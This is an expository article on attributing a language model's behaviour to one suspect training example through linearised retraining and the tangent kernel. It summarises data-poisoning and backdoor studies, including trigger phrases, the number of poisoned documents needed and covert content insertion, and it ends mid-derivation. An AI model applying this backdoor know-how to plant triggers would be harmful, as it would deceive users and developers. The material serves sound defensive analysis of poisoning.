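# Estimating the effect of one poisoned training example by linearised retraining

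## What does it mean for one training example to change a model's behaviour?

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to move the network's output on each training example towards a target. The same weights produce all of the network's answers, so an example about one subject can change an answer about another. The field of training data attribution aims to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples behind it. Linearised retraining, one of its methods, replaces the network with a first-order approximation, so that a formula gives the effect of adding or removing an example without training the model again.

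One use for such a tool is investigating data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, where the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model and the attacker controls only some of the data. Many attacks rely on a trigger, such as an odd word in the prompt. The model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

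Suppose a model's owner finds a training example that looks planted. This suspect example consists of an input x′ and a target y′, which is a label for a classifier and a piece of text for a language model. The owner wants to know how it affected the model's answers on other inputs. A query is any input x on which the owner checks the model's behaviour.

### Why the damage can appear on unrelated inputs

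One training example often changes a model's answers to queries that don't resemble it, so testing only similar queries can miss much of the effect. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained language models on one invented text per experiment. After training on a text that linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. This spillover was much weaker, though still present, on prompts about a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

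Other cases have less surface resemblance still. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoned reasoning model that worked a commercial VPN service into its answers, a habit it had acquired from training examples about organic chemistry. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) recounts earlier findings of the same kind, among them that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave on prompts with no connection to programming. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset.)

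Routine testing does not reliably catch such changes. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on data that taught them to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year into creative writing. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, and the inserted item appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

### The retraining effect

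To say that an example "changed" a model is to compare it with another model, one that never saw the example. Write D for the training data including the suspect example z′ = (x′, y′), A(D) for the weights that training on D produces, and m(θ; x) for some number measured on query x when the weights are θ. The retraining effect of z′ on x is then

$$\Delta(x) = m(A(D);\,x) \;-\; m(A(D \setminus z');\,x).$$

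A positive value means the example raised the measured number. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this kind of quantity pointwise influence because it concerns one training example and one query.

A model with a single weight illustrates the retraining effect. The line y = wx, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), fits exactly with w = 2. Adding a suspect example at (5, 1.2), an outlier that Hammoudeh and Lowd use in their own illustration, lowers the best weight to 34/39, or about 0.87. On the query x = 2 the output drops from 4 to 1.74, a retraining effect of −2.26. On the query x = 10 it drops from 20 to 8.72, an effect of −11.28. At the suspect example's input, x′ = 5, the effect is −5.64, which leaves the output at 4.36, still far from the planted target of 1.2. A suspect example can therefore do harm even if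 the model hasn't learned the planted answer, and the largest change may be at a different input.

The definition also makes the effect depend, sometimes heavily, on all the other training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for prompts from a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of unrelated prompts that mentioned Michael. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. The experiment varied the clean data rather than removing single examples, but it suggests that the same suspect example could be nearly harmless in one dataset and harmful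 in another, and inspecting the example alone cannot tell us which.

### What to measure on the query

The owner chooses the number m, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. For a classifier, m could be the class score, which is the raw number the network computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. It could also be the margin, which is the score of one class minus the highest score among the other classes. If a suspect example raises every class score by 3, the margins and the model's decisions do not change. An owner who cares about decisions should therefore measure the margin.

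A language model has no fixed list of classes, so the usual substitute is the log-probability of a given reply: how likely the model is to produce exactly this text y after the prompt x. It is a sum over the reply's tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small shifts add up. If the suspect example adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each token in a 200-token reply, the total rises by 4 and the reply becomes about 55 times as likely, even though no single token became much more likely. Someone also has to choose which reply to measure. A poisoned model might express the planted idea in other words, and then the log-probability of one fixed reply would understate the change.

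Studies of poisoning more often report a success rate, the share of sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This is closer to what users experience, but it can miss changes in the probability of rare replies. If a reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log-probability rises by 6.9, yet a hundred sampled answers would probably not contain it. The DeepMind team avoided this problem by comparing the probability of a keyword such as "vermilion" before and after training, averaged over a set of prompts. Their comparison does not quite measure a retraining effect, because the model saw the invented text in batches with seven ordinary texts, which also changed the weights.

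### Three questions that sound alike

"What did this example do to the model?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different pair of models.

- **Addition.** What would happen if the owner took the finished model and trained it further on the suspect example? The comparison is between the finished model and the same model after the extra training.
- **Same-run removal.** What would this very model have been without the example? Here the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice stay as they were, and only the example goes.
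- **Average removal.** What would a new training run without the example produce, on average over those random choices, compared with a new run that includes it?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying data attribution often conflate the two kinds of removal. They point out that data a model sees late in training influences it more, so an example's estimated effect depends on whether the order of the data stays fixed. A suspect example in the last few steps may have strongly affected this particular model. If the data were reshuffled, the same example would usually come earlier, so its average effect could be much smaller.

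Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference precise. Let f be the output of a model trained on some altered dataset, which varies from run to run, and let f̂ be an estimate of it. The expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

A better method can shrink the first term. The second is run-to-run noise, which no method that looks only at the data can reduce. Same-run removal fixes all the random choices, so the second term vanishes and a perfect prediction becomes possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom also note that averaging perfect same-run answers over many random seeds would give a perfect answer about new runs, but that a perfect answer about the average reveals little about one particular model.

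An average over retraining runs can also hide an example's effect on how much the runs differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a small regression problem in which the training point whose removal most changed the mean output was not the one whose removal most changed the whole distribution of outputs. Removing the second point shifted the mean only modestly but made the outputs vary far more from run to run. A poisoned example could plausibly act like that, with little effect in most runs and a large effect in a few, though the experiment did not involve poisoning.

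The owner needs same-run removal to find out whether a planted example caused an incident with a deployed model, and average removal if they are about to clean the dataset and train a replacement. Addition suits an example that has not yet been used in training, and it is by far the easiest to test. But it can be a badly misleading substitute for removal. A model that already reproduces the planted target has little left to learn from a second copy, so addition may show almost no effect where removal would show a large one.

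### Why not simply retrain?

Retraining is the right method for one suspect example and a small model, but it becomes impractical at scale. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the direct method, leave-one-out, as training a separate model for each suspect example on all the data except that example. A thousand suspects need a thousand training runs, plus one with everything included. Average removal needs even more, since each dataset requires several runs with different random seeds, and smaller effects require more seeds. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that determining one example's exact effect on a neural network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm solves all such cases efficiently.

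The DeepMind team ran 1,320 separate experiments for a given model, one for each invented text. This was feasible because each experiment continued training an existing model for only 20 to 40 steps. The experiments therefore tested the effect of adding a text to training. Removing 1,320 texts one by one from a model's original training data would have required 1,320 full training runs.

### How realistic is a single poison?

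In theory, one training example can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In ordinary least squares, a single bad point can move the fitted weights arbitrarily far. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one planted example can install a trigger in regularised linear models and in a common type of neural network, even if the attacker has never seen the rest of the data. The attacker must still know some coarse facts about the data and the training procedure. The team did not study whether a filter for unusual examples would catch the planted one, and they did not test large language models.

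The best-known evidence for language models concerns hundreds of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on roughly 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With three random seeds per setting, this came to 72 models.

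The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as visible damage, and by the end of training the rises exceeded 200.

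Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples for a related attack, using fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion weights. PoisonForge added only 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, and 11 of the 12 models showed the planted content in more than 70% of relevant answers under their most vulnerable configuration. The average across all configurations was 38.8%. The models trained on each poisoned example six times.

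These thresholds are not fixed. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data, but it seems that they can. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens showed the planted behaviour on only about 1% of prompts after 50,000 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts allowed per prompt. That result comes from a single random seed, but 50,000 is 200 times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

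The closest evidence about one example in a language model comes from the DeepMind study, in which training on a single text three times, 20 steps apart, was enough to cause a measurable spillover. The spillover was strongest for texts whose keyword the model had assigned a low probability beforehand. So one example can have an effect that a sensitive measurement detects, even if a reliable trigger usually takes dozens or hundreds of examples.

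A retraining effect near zero does not show that a suspect example is harmless, because other poisoned examples may produce the same behaviour without it. If an attacker planted 500 documents and 250 would have been enough to produce the behaviour, removing any one of them should change almost nothing, while removing all 500 would remove the behaviour. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a related group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects.

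## How can a formula stand in for retraining?

For most neural networks, the only way to find the final weights is to run the training. This usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a model that is linear in its weights, a formula gives the final weights directly, and a shorter formula gives the change that an extra training example would cause. Linearised retraining applies both formulas to the network's first-order approximation.

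### The linearised model

We write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. To keep the algebra short, we assume the output is a single number, such as one class score. The weight gradient g(x) lists how fast that number changes as each weight changes. If the entry for one weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

The approximation also needs reference weights θ₀ to expand around. These could be the random weights before training, a pretrained checkpoint or the weights of a finished model. The linearised model starts from the output at θ₀ and adds the effect of every weight change, as though the rates in g(x) stayed constant:

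$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + g(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

A network with two weights shows when linearisation is accurate. Let the output be abx, where x = 1 and the reference weights are a = b = 1. If training raises both weights to 1.1, the true output is 1.21 and the linearised model gives 1.2. If training doubles both weights, the true output is 4 and the linearised model gives 3. The linearised model leaves out the product of the two changes, which matters only when the changes are large.

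The model is linear in its weights but usually not in its inputs. The gradient g(x) can be a complicated function of x, so a linearised image classifier can still distinguish horses from planes.

### The tangent kernel

Suppose the model takes one gradient step on the suspect example (x′, y′), and that training minimises half the squared error, ½(y′ − f(x′))². The residual is the gap y′ − f(x′) between the target and the output. With learning rate η, the step changes the weights by η(y′ − f(x′)) g(x′). In the linearised model, the output on a query x therefore changes by

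$$\eta\,k(x,x')\,\big(y'-f(x')\big), \qquad k(x,x') = g(x)\cdot g(x').$$

The function k is the empirical tangent kernel. It is large when the outputs on x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way. Two inputs can look nothing alike and still have similar gradients, which is one way a suspect example can change answers on unrelated subjects.

In a real network the gradients change as the weights move, so the kernel changes too. The formulas below ignore this kernel drift.

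### What the infinite-width theory proves

A network's width is the number of units in its hidden layers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, as the width tends to infinity, the kernel at the random starting weights approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant during training, so an infinitely wide network trains exactly like a linear model. Each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but there are so many units that the output still changes by a useful amount.

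Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for squared error and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network of width n and its linearised model stays of order 1/√n throughout training. Quadrupling the width should therefore roughly halve the bound on this gap.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives explicit widths for networks with one hidden layer, which a rate alone does not provide. Its theorem, whose proof a computer checked step by step, guarantees that the kernel stays close to its starting value and that the training error shrinks exponentially. The theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 training examples and at least 10¹⁶ for 32. No practical network is anywhere near that wide, but the requirement is sufficient rather than necessary, so narrower networks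 may still behave almost linearly.

Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images, and its outputs closely followed the linearised prediction. They found similar agreement for a wide residual network, a common type of image model, trained on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The prediction error shrank as they widened the networks and grew as they added training data. But in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found several areas in which the infinite-width limit does not predict the behaviour of wide versions of practical architectures.

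The usual response is to replace the infinite-width kernel with one calculated from the actual network's gradients. Lee and colleagues found that this empirical kernel gave better predictions, because training changed the kernel less than finite width did. In their experiments with networks of width n, the change during training was of order 1/n, while the empirical kernel differed from its infinite-width limit by an amount of order 1/√n. If both constants were 1, these would be 0.0001 and 0.01 for a network of width 10,000. Using the empirical kernel removes the larger error but leaves the one caused by training.

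Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels*, made the same choice when they used the method to predict the effect of labelling a new image. They reasoned that a local approximation may be good enough for a local change, such as retraining with one more example, even when the infinite-width theory fits the network poorly. This intuition is plausible but unproven.

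### Solving the training run on paper

Let X be the existing training inputs, Y their targets and K the kernel matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Assume that no training gradient is a linear combination of the others, so K has an inverse. This requires at least as many weights as examples.

If the gradient steps are very small, training becomes a smooth motion that calculus can handle. The weights move along the training gradients, each in proportion to its example's residual. The outputs on the training data therefore change at the rate ηK times the residuals, which makes the residuals decay as

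$$r(t) = e^{-\eta t K}\,r(0).$$

Adding up the weight changes over time gives the output on any query, a solution that Lee and colleagues write out in full:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t K}\big)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The last factor contains the initial residuals, and the factor before it gives the share of them that training has removed by time t. Multiplying by K⁻¹ converts the required output changes into an amount of each training gradient, and k(x, X) converts those amounts into a change in the output on the query.

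The finite-time factor, I − e^(−ηtK), matters because training removes some errors much faster than others. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the training set that decay independently. By time t, training has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−ημt) of a pattern with eigenvalue μ. At ηt = 10, it has removed more than 99.99% of a pattern with eigenvalue 1 but less than 10% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the model fits its data completely.

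If training runs long enough, the finite-time factor becomes the identity matrix and the linearised model fits every target. Many different weights would do that, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent on the linearised model, with a small enough learning rate, ends at the zero-error weights closest to where it started. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves the same result for linear regression trained on one example at a time, which is closer to how people train large models. Neither proof covers the original network, whose gradients change during training.

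This closest-point property also means that the linearised model reaches the same weights through warm or cold retraining, provided both runs continue until they fit the data. In warm retraining, the owner trains on the clean data, then adds the suspect example and continues. In cold retraining, the owner returns to the original starting weights and trains on everything at once. Mohamadi and colleagues proved the corresponding result for infinitely wide networks. In a finite network, the two methods can produce different results.

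The closed-form solution also depends on squared error, whereas language models usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the target text. A network trained with cross-entropy still has a linearised model, but that model's training has to be computed numerically. Lee and colleagues also found that, under cross-entropy, the gap between a network and its linearised model could grow much larger late in training.

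### Adding one example

Now take a linearised model f that already fits its clean data X, and add the suspect example (x′, y′). Retraining changes the weights by some combination of gradients: an amount c′ of the suspect gradient g(x′), plus a list c of amounts of the clean gradients. Two conditions determine these amounts. The outputs on the clean data must end up unchanged, and the output on x′ must move to y′:

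$$K\,c + k(X,x')\,c' = 0,$$
$$k(x',X)\,c + k(x',x')\,c' = y' - f(x').$$

The condition on the clean data gives c = −K⁻¹k(X, x′)c′. Substituting this into the condition on the suspect example leaves one equation for c′. To write the answer compactly, define the conditional kernel

$$s(x,x') = k(x,x') - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x').$$

Then c′ = (y′ − f(x′)) / s(x′, x′), and the output on a query shifts by

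$$f_{+}(x) - f(x) = \frac{s(x,x')}{s(x',x')}\,\big(y' - f(x')\big).$$

The technique, block inversion, reuses K⁻¹, so the owner can invert K once and then test many suspect examples without inverting a larger matrix each time. Hayase and Oh used the same identity to design poisoned examples.

The residual y′ − f(x′) measures how far the clean model's output is from the suspect target. If the two are equal, adding the example changes nothing.

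The numerator s(x, x′) is the part of the kernel between query and suspect that the clean data doesn't account for. Subtracting from the query and suspect gradients their projections onto the clean gradients leaves two remainders, and s(x, x′) is the inner product of these remainders. If the query is itself a clean training example, its remainder is zero, and so is the shift. Other training examples can therefore protect some queries from a poison and leave others exposed.

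The denominator s(x′, x′) is the squared length of the suspect example's remainder. Dividing by it makes the ratio 1 at x = x′, so the model's output there equals the planted target. If the denominator is small, a small remainder has to produce the whole required change, and the model's outputs can change greatly for queries that share that remainder.

Statisticians had this formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In Kriging, which estimates a quantity between measured locations, the conditional kernel is the covariance that remains after accounting for the existing measurements. *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation* (Chevalier and Ginsbourger, 2012) gives an update of the same form for a new measurement, which is the residual multiplied by the ratio of conditional covariance to conditional variance.

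### When the model does not fit its data

Real models rarely fit every training target. If the existing data still has residuals r = Y − f(X), training the linearised model to convergence would change the query's output by k(x, X)K⁻¹r even without the suspect example. With the suspect example included, the total change is

$$k(x,X)K^{-1}r + \frac{s(x,x')}{s(x',x')}\Big(y' - f(x') - k(x',X)K^{-1}r\Big).$$

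Only the part after the plus sign is the effect of retraining. The rest is ordinary learning that the current model has not finished, so subtracting the current model's output from the predicted retrained output would wrongly count both.

Inside the large brackets, the correction replaces the current output on x′ with the output the model would have after fitting its clean data. Mohamadi and colleagues include this correction in their update. Their printed definition of one intermediate vector is missing an inverse sign, so an implementation needs K⁻¹k(X, x′) there.

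The formula also assumes that the current model has not yet trained on the suspect example, so removing an example from a deployed model needs a different formula.

### How far the weights must move

The same derivation gives the predicted weight displacement, the distance between the weights after training with the suspect example and the weights after training without it. The weight change is c′ times the remainder of the suspect gradient, and that remainder has length √s(x′, x′). The displacement is therefore

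$$\|\Delta\theta\| = \frac{|y'-f(x')|}{\sqrt{s(x',x')}}.$$

The linearised model is reliable only near its reference weights, so a large displacement means the predicted shift may be wrong. The owner can check the displacement without retraining. This check is incomplete because some networks curve more sharply than others, and for those the approximation may fail at a smaller displacement.

The displacement also limits the damage that the linearised model can predict, because the output on a query x can shift by at most the displacement times √s(x, x). When s(x, x) = 0, the clean data fully determines the output on x, so the poisoned example cannot change it.

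The same ratio appears in work on approximating functions from a small number of samples. *Sampling based approximation of linear functionals in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) describes an algorithm that chooses as each new sample the point for which the residual divided by the "power function", which is √s, is largest. In the terms used here, this is the point that would move the weights furthest.

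### A worked example

A model with three weights is small enough to check by hand. Its output starts at 0 on every input. The clean data has two examples, one with gradient (1, 0, 0) and target −1, the other with gradient (0, 1, 0) and target +1. Training moves the weights by (−1, 1, 0), which fits both examples.

Suspect A has gradient (1, 0, 1) and target +1. The clean model's output on it is −1, so the residual is 2. The clean data accounts for the first entry of the gradient and leaves (0, 0, 1), so s(x′, x′) = 1 and the displacement is 2. Retraining must raise the output on A by 2 without changing the outputs on the clean examples, which it can do only by raising the third weight by 2.

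A query with gradient (1, 0, 0.5) has the remainder (0, 0, 0.5). Its conditional kernel with A is 0.5, so its output shifts by (0.5 / 1) × 2 = 1. A query with gradient (1, 0, 0) has no remainder, so its output does not shift, even though its ordinary kernel with A is 1.

Suspect B has gradient (1, 0, 0.2) and the same target, +1. It is nearly a copy of the clean example with gradient (1, 0, 0), but its target contradicts that example's target. The residual is again 2. The remainder is (0, 0, 0.2), so s(x′, x′) = 0.04 and the displacement is 2 / 0.2 = 10. The predicted shift on the query (1, 0, 0.5) is (0.1 / 0.04) × 2 = 5, five times the shift from A. Learning the clean data moved the weights by only √2 ≈ 1.4. In a real network, a displacement seven times as large would be a good reason to doubt the predicted shift.

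The result also depends on which clean examples are present. If the clean example (1, 0, 0) were missing, suspect A would have a residual of 1 and s(x′, x′) = 2. It would shift the query (1, 0, 0.5) by 0.75. It would also shift the query (1, 0, 0) by 0.5, although it had no effect on that query before.

### Why one gradient step is not enough

It would take less computation to take one gradient step on the suspect example and measure how the output on the query changes. With suspect A and a learning rate of 0.5, one step from the clean model adds (1, 0, 1) to the weights. The output on A rises from −1 to 1, so the step fits the planted target exactly. But the step also raises the output on (1, 0, 0) from −1 to 0, so the model no longer fits that clean example. The output on the query (1, 0, 0.5) shifts by 1.5 instead of 1.

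Full retraining corrects this because it also includes steps on the clean data. Refitting the clean example brings the first weight back down to −1, which lowers the output on A again. The next step on A raises the first and third weights by 0.5 each, and another step on the clean example undoes the change to the first. Over successive rounds, the third weight rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and eventually to its final value of 2. For suspect B the same process is much slower. Each round closes less than 4% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes 18 rounds.

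One step can also rank the suspect examples in the wrong order. At a learning rate of 0.5, it shifts the query (1, 0, 0.5) by 1.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so A looks more harmful. After full retraining, the shifts are 1 for A and 5 for B. The one-step score gets the order wrong because it uses the ordinary kernel k, which does not account for how the clean data limits the change. In their active learning experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues also found one-step updates a poor substitute for retraining.

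### Unfinished training and the ridge term

Full convergence is also an idealisation, and a poor one for suspect B. Suppose the owner takes the clean model, adds the suspect example and trains the linearised model on all three examples until ηt = 10. By then, suspect A has had nearly its full effect and shifted the prediction for the query (1, 0, 0.5) by 1.00. Suspect B has shifted it by only 1.76 out of an eventual 5. The model trained with B also misses the target for the clean example (1, 0, 0) by 0.82, because it has not trained long enough to fit two similar inputs with opposite targets.

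A ridge term has a similar effect and is easier to put in a formula. It is a penalty on distance from the reference weights. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

and the solution has K + λI wherever K⁻¹ previously required K. *Kernel Methods for Surrogate Modeling* (2019) gives an incremental version that adds λ to the kernel's diagonal. For one new example, the shift becomes

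$$\frac{s_\lambda(x,x')}{s_\lambda(x',x')+\lambda}\,\big(y'-f_\lambda(x')\big),$$

where f_λ is the clean model trained with the penalty and s_λ is the conditional kernel computed with K + λI. The λ in the denominator prevents a tiny s_λ(x′, x′) from producing an enormous shift. It also means that the model no longer fits the suspect target exactly. The weight displacement cannot exceed |y′ − f_λ(x′)| / (2√λ), however closely the suspect example resembles the clean data.

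With λ = 0.1, the predicted shift from B on the query (1, 0, 0.5) falls from 5 to 1.58, while the shift from A falls only from 1 to 0.95. The weight displacement for B falls from 10 to about 1.8. Both predicted shifts are close to those at ηt = 10, where 1/(ηt) is also 0.1.

| Prediction for the three-weight model | Suspect A (1, 0, 1) | Suspect B (1, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional kernel s(x′, x′) | 1 | 0.04 |
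| Weight displacement, full retraining | 2 | 10 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0.5), full retraining | 1 | 5 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0.5), one step | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0.5), training to ηt = 10 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0.5), ridge of 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0), full retraining | 0 | 0 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0), one step | 1 | 1 |
| Shift on (1, 0, 0), training to ηt = 10 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
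| Shift on (1, 0, 0), ridge of 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Researchers have noticed the same resemblance in real networks. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) reports that penalties closely related to kernel ridge regression performed much like early stopping. For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalising distance from the pretrained weights leads to ridge regression with the tangent kernel. The paper describes the ridge strength as qualitatively inverse to the number of training steps. Its argument relies on the penalty to keep the model near its starting point, and it acknowledges that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay in the linear regime.

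The ridge formula also covers cases where K has no inverse. The straight line y = wx from the earlier example has one weight and three clean points, so the clean gradients completely cover the suspect gradient and s(x′, x′) is zero. The one-point formula then gives zero divided by zero. But as λ shrinks towards zero, the ridge version approaches

$$\frac{x\,x'}{1^2+2^2+3^2+x'^2}\,\big(y'-2x'\big).$$

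For the suspect point (5, 1.2) and the query x = 2, this is (10 / 39) × (−8.8), or −2.26, which exactly matches the effect of refitting the line. When K is invertible, the ridge formula approaches the original formula as the ridge goes to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the underlying result that, as the penalty goes to zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm fit that gradient flow reaches from the origin without a penalty.

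### Several suspect examples at once

An owner who suspects a group of examples can add them all at once. Multiplication by the inverse of a matrix then replaces the division by s(x′, x′), and the matrix contains the conditional kernel between every pair of suspected examples. Adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer whenever the examples overlap. Chevalier and Ginsbourger wrote their paper to correct a similar error in an earlier formula for the uncertainty left after several measurements, which ignored the covariances between those measurements. In their test case, the earlier formula gave 3/8 instead of the correct 1/8.

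The group formula with a ridge term quantifies the earlier point that removing one of many poisoned examples may change almost nothing. Suppose an attacker plants n identical copies of one example, with s_λ(x′, x′) = 1 and λ = 1. Together they move the output on x′ by n / (n + 1) of the residual, which is the gap to the planted target. Ten copies close 91% of this gap and nine close 90%, so removing one copy has about a hundredth of the effect of removing all ten.

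## What did the active learning experiments show?

Active learning reduces labelling costs by labelling only the examples that should help the model most. A team trains a model on a small labelled dataset, picks examples from a large unlabelled pool, pays people to label them, and trains again. Mohamadi and colleagues developed their update formula for picking the examples.

Most selection rules use only the current model. Entropy sampling, for instance, picks the examples whose labels the model is least sure of, which can waste money on labelling images that are hard for anyone to classify. Look-ahead selection ranks each candidate by how the model would change after training on it. *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025) describes a classic version, expected error reduction, which picks the example expected to lower the model's future error the most but is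 infeasible for complex models because it requires repeated retraining.

A rule that needs less computation takes one gradient step on each candidate and measures how far the weights move. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), which studies neural network models of how buildings heat and cool, warns that this local linear estimate may become unreliable where the loss is highly nonlinear. The rule also does not measure how the weight change affects the model's predictions.

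Look-ahead selection resembles the poisoning problem. The candidate corresponds to the suspect example, and the queries come from the rest of the pool. The main difference is that the candidate has no label yet, so someone has to guess one.

### The selection score

Mohamadi and colleagues guess the label that the current model finds most likely. They then use the linearised model to predict the outputs after retraining with that label, and add up the changes over the unlabelled pool U:

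$$A(x') = \sum_{x\in U}\big\|f_{+}(x)-f(x)\big\|.$$

The candidates with the highest scores go to the human labellers. An older score, expected model output change, averages over all possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mohamadi and colleagues found no significant difference between averaging over all labels and using only one. Using one label divides the computation by the number of classes.

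If the model already fits its labelled data, the one-point formula splits the score into two factors:

$$A(x') = \big\|y'-f(x')\big\| \times \frac{\sum_{x\in U}|s(x,x')|}{s(x',x')}.$$

The first factor is the size of the residual, and the second is how strongly the candidate is related to the rest of the pool after accounting for the existing labelled data. If the model has not finished fitting its data, the score also includes the effect of the remaining training, which is the same for every candidate.

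A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so the full kernel has a 10 × 10 block for every pair of images. Mohamadi and colleagues use the gradient of only one output and treat the classes as independent. The same team's *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) examines a close variant based on the sum of the outputs. The variant reduced the memory needed for CIFAR-10 from 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes. On the MNIST selection task, it matched the full kernel's accuracy in about 15% of the time.

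The classes are far from independent in practical networks, and the approximate and full kernels grew further apart during training. Yet their predictions became almost identical within 50 passes over the data, which the team could not explain. If an owner uses the approximate kernel to investigate a poison, the predicted class scores of every query must shift in the same proportions, with only the size and sign of the shift varying. A poison labelled "truck" could not raise the "truck" score on one query and mainly the "ship" score on another, although this might happen in a real network.

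### Why warm and cold retraining agree

An active learner retrains many times, usually by continuing from its current weights. Predictions of the result would be harder to justify if it depended on the order in which the labels arrived. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore proved that an infinitely wide network gives the same outputs whether it is retrained this way on a growing series of datasets or trained once from scratch on the last one.

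They first show that the total training movement stays bounded over all the stages, so the kernel stays constant. The rest is algebra. Let X₁ be the inputs of the first dataset and X₂ those of the second, which includes the first. Let K₁ and K₂ be their kernel matrices, Y₁ the first set of targets and f₀ the starting model. Subtracting the cold result from the warm one leaves

$$\Big[k(x,X_1)-k(x,X_2)K_2^{-1}k(X_2,X_1)\Big]\,K_1^{-1}\big(Y_1-f_0(X_1)\big).$$

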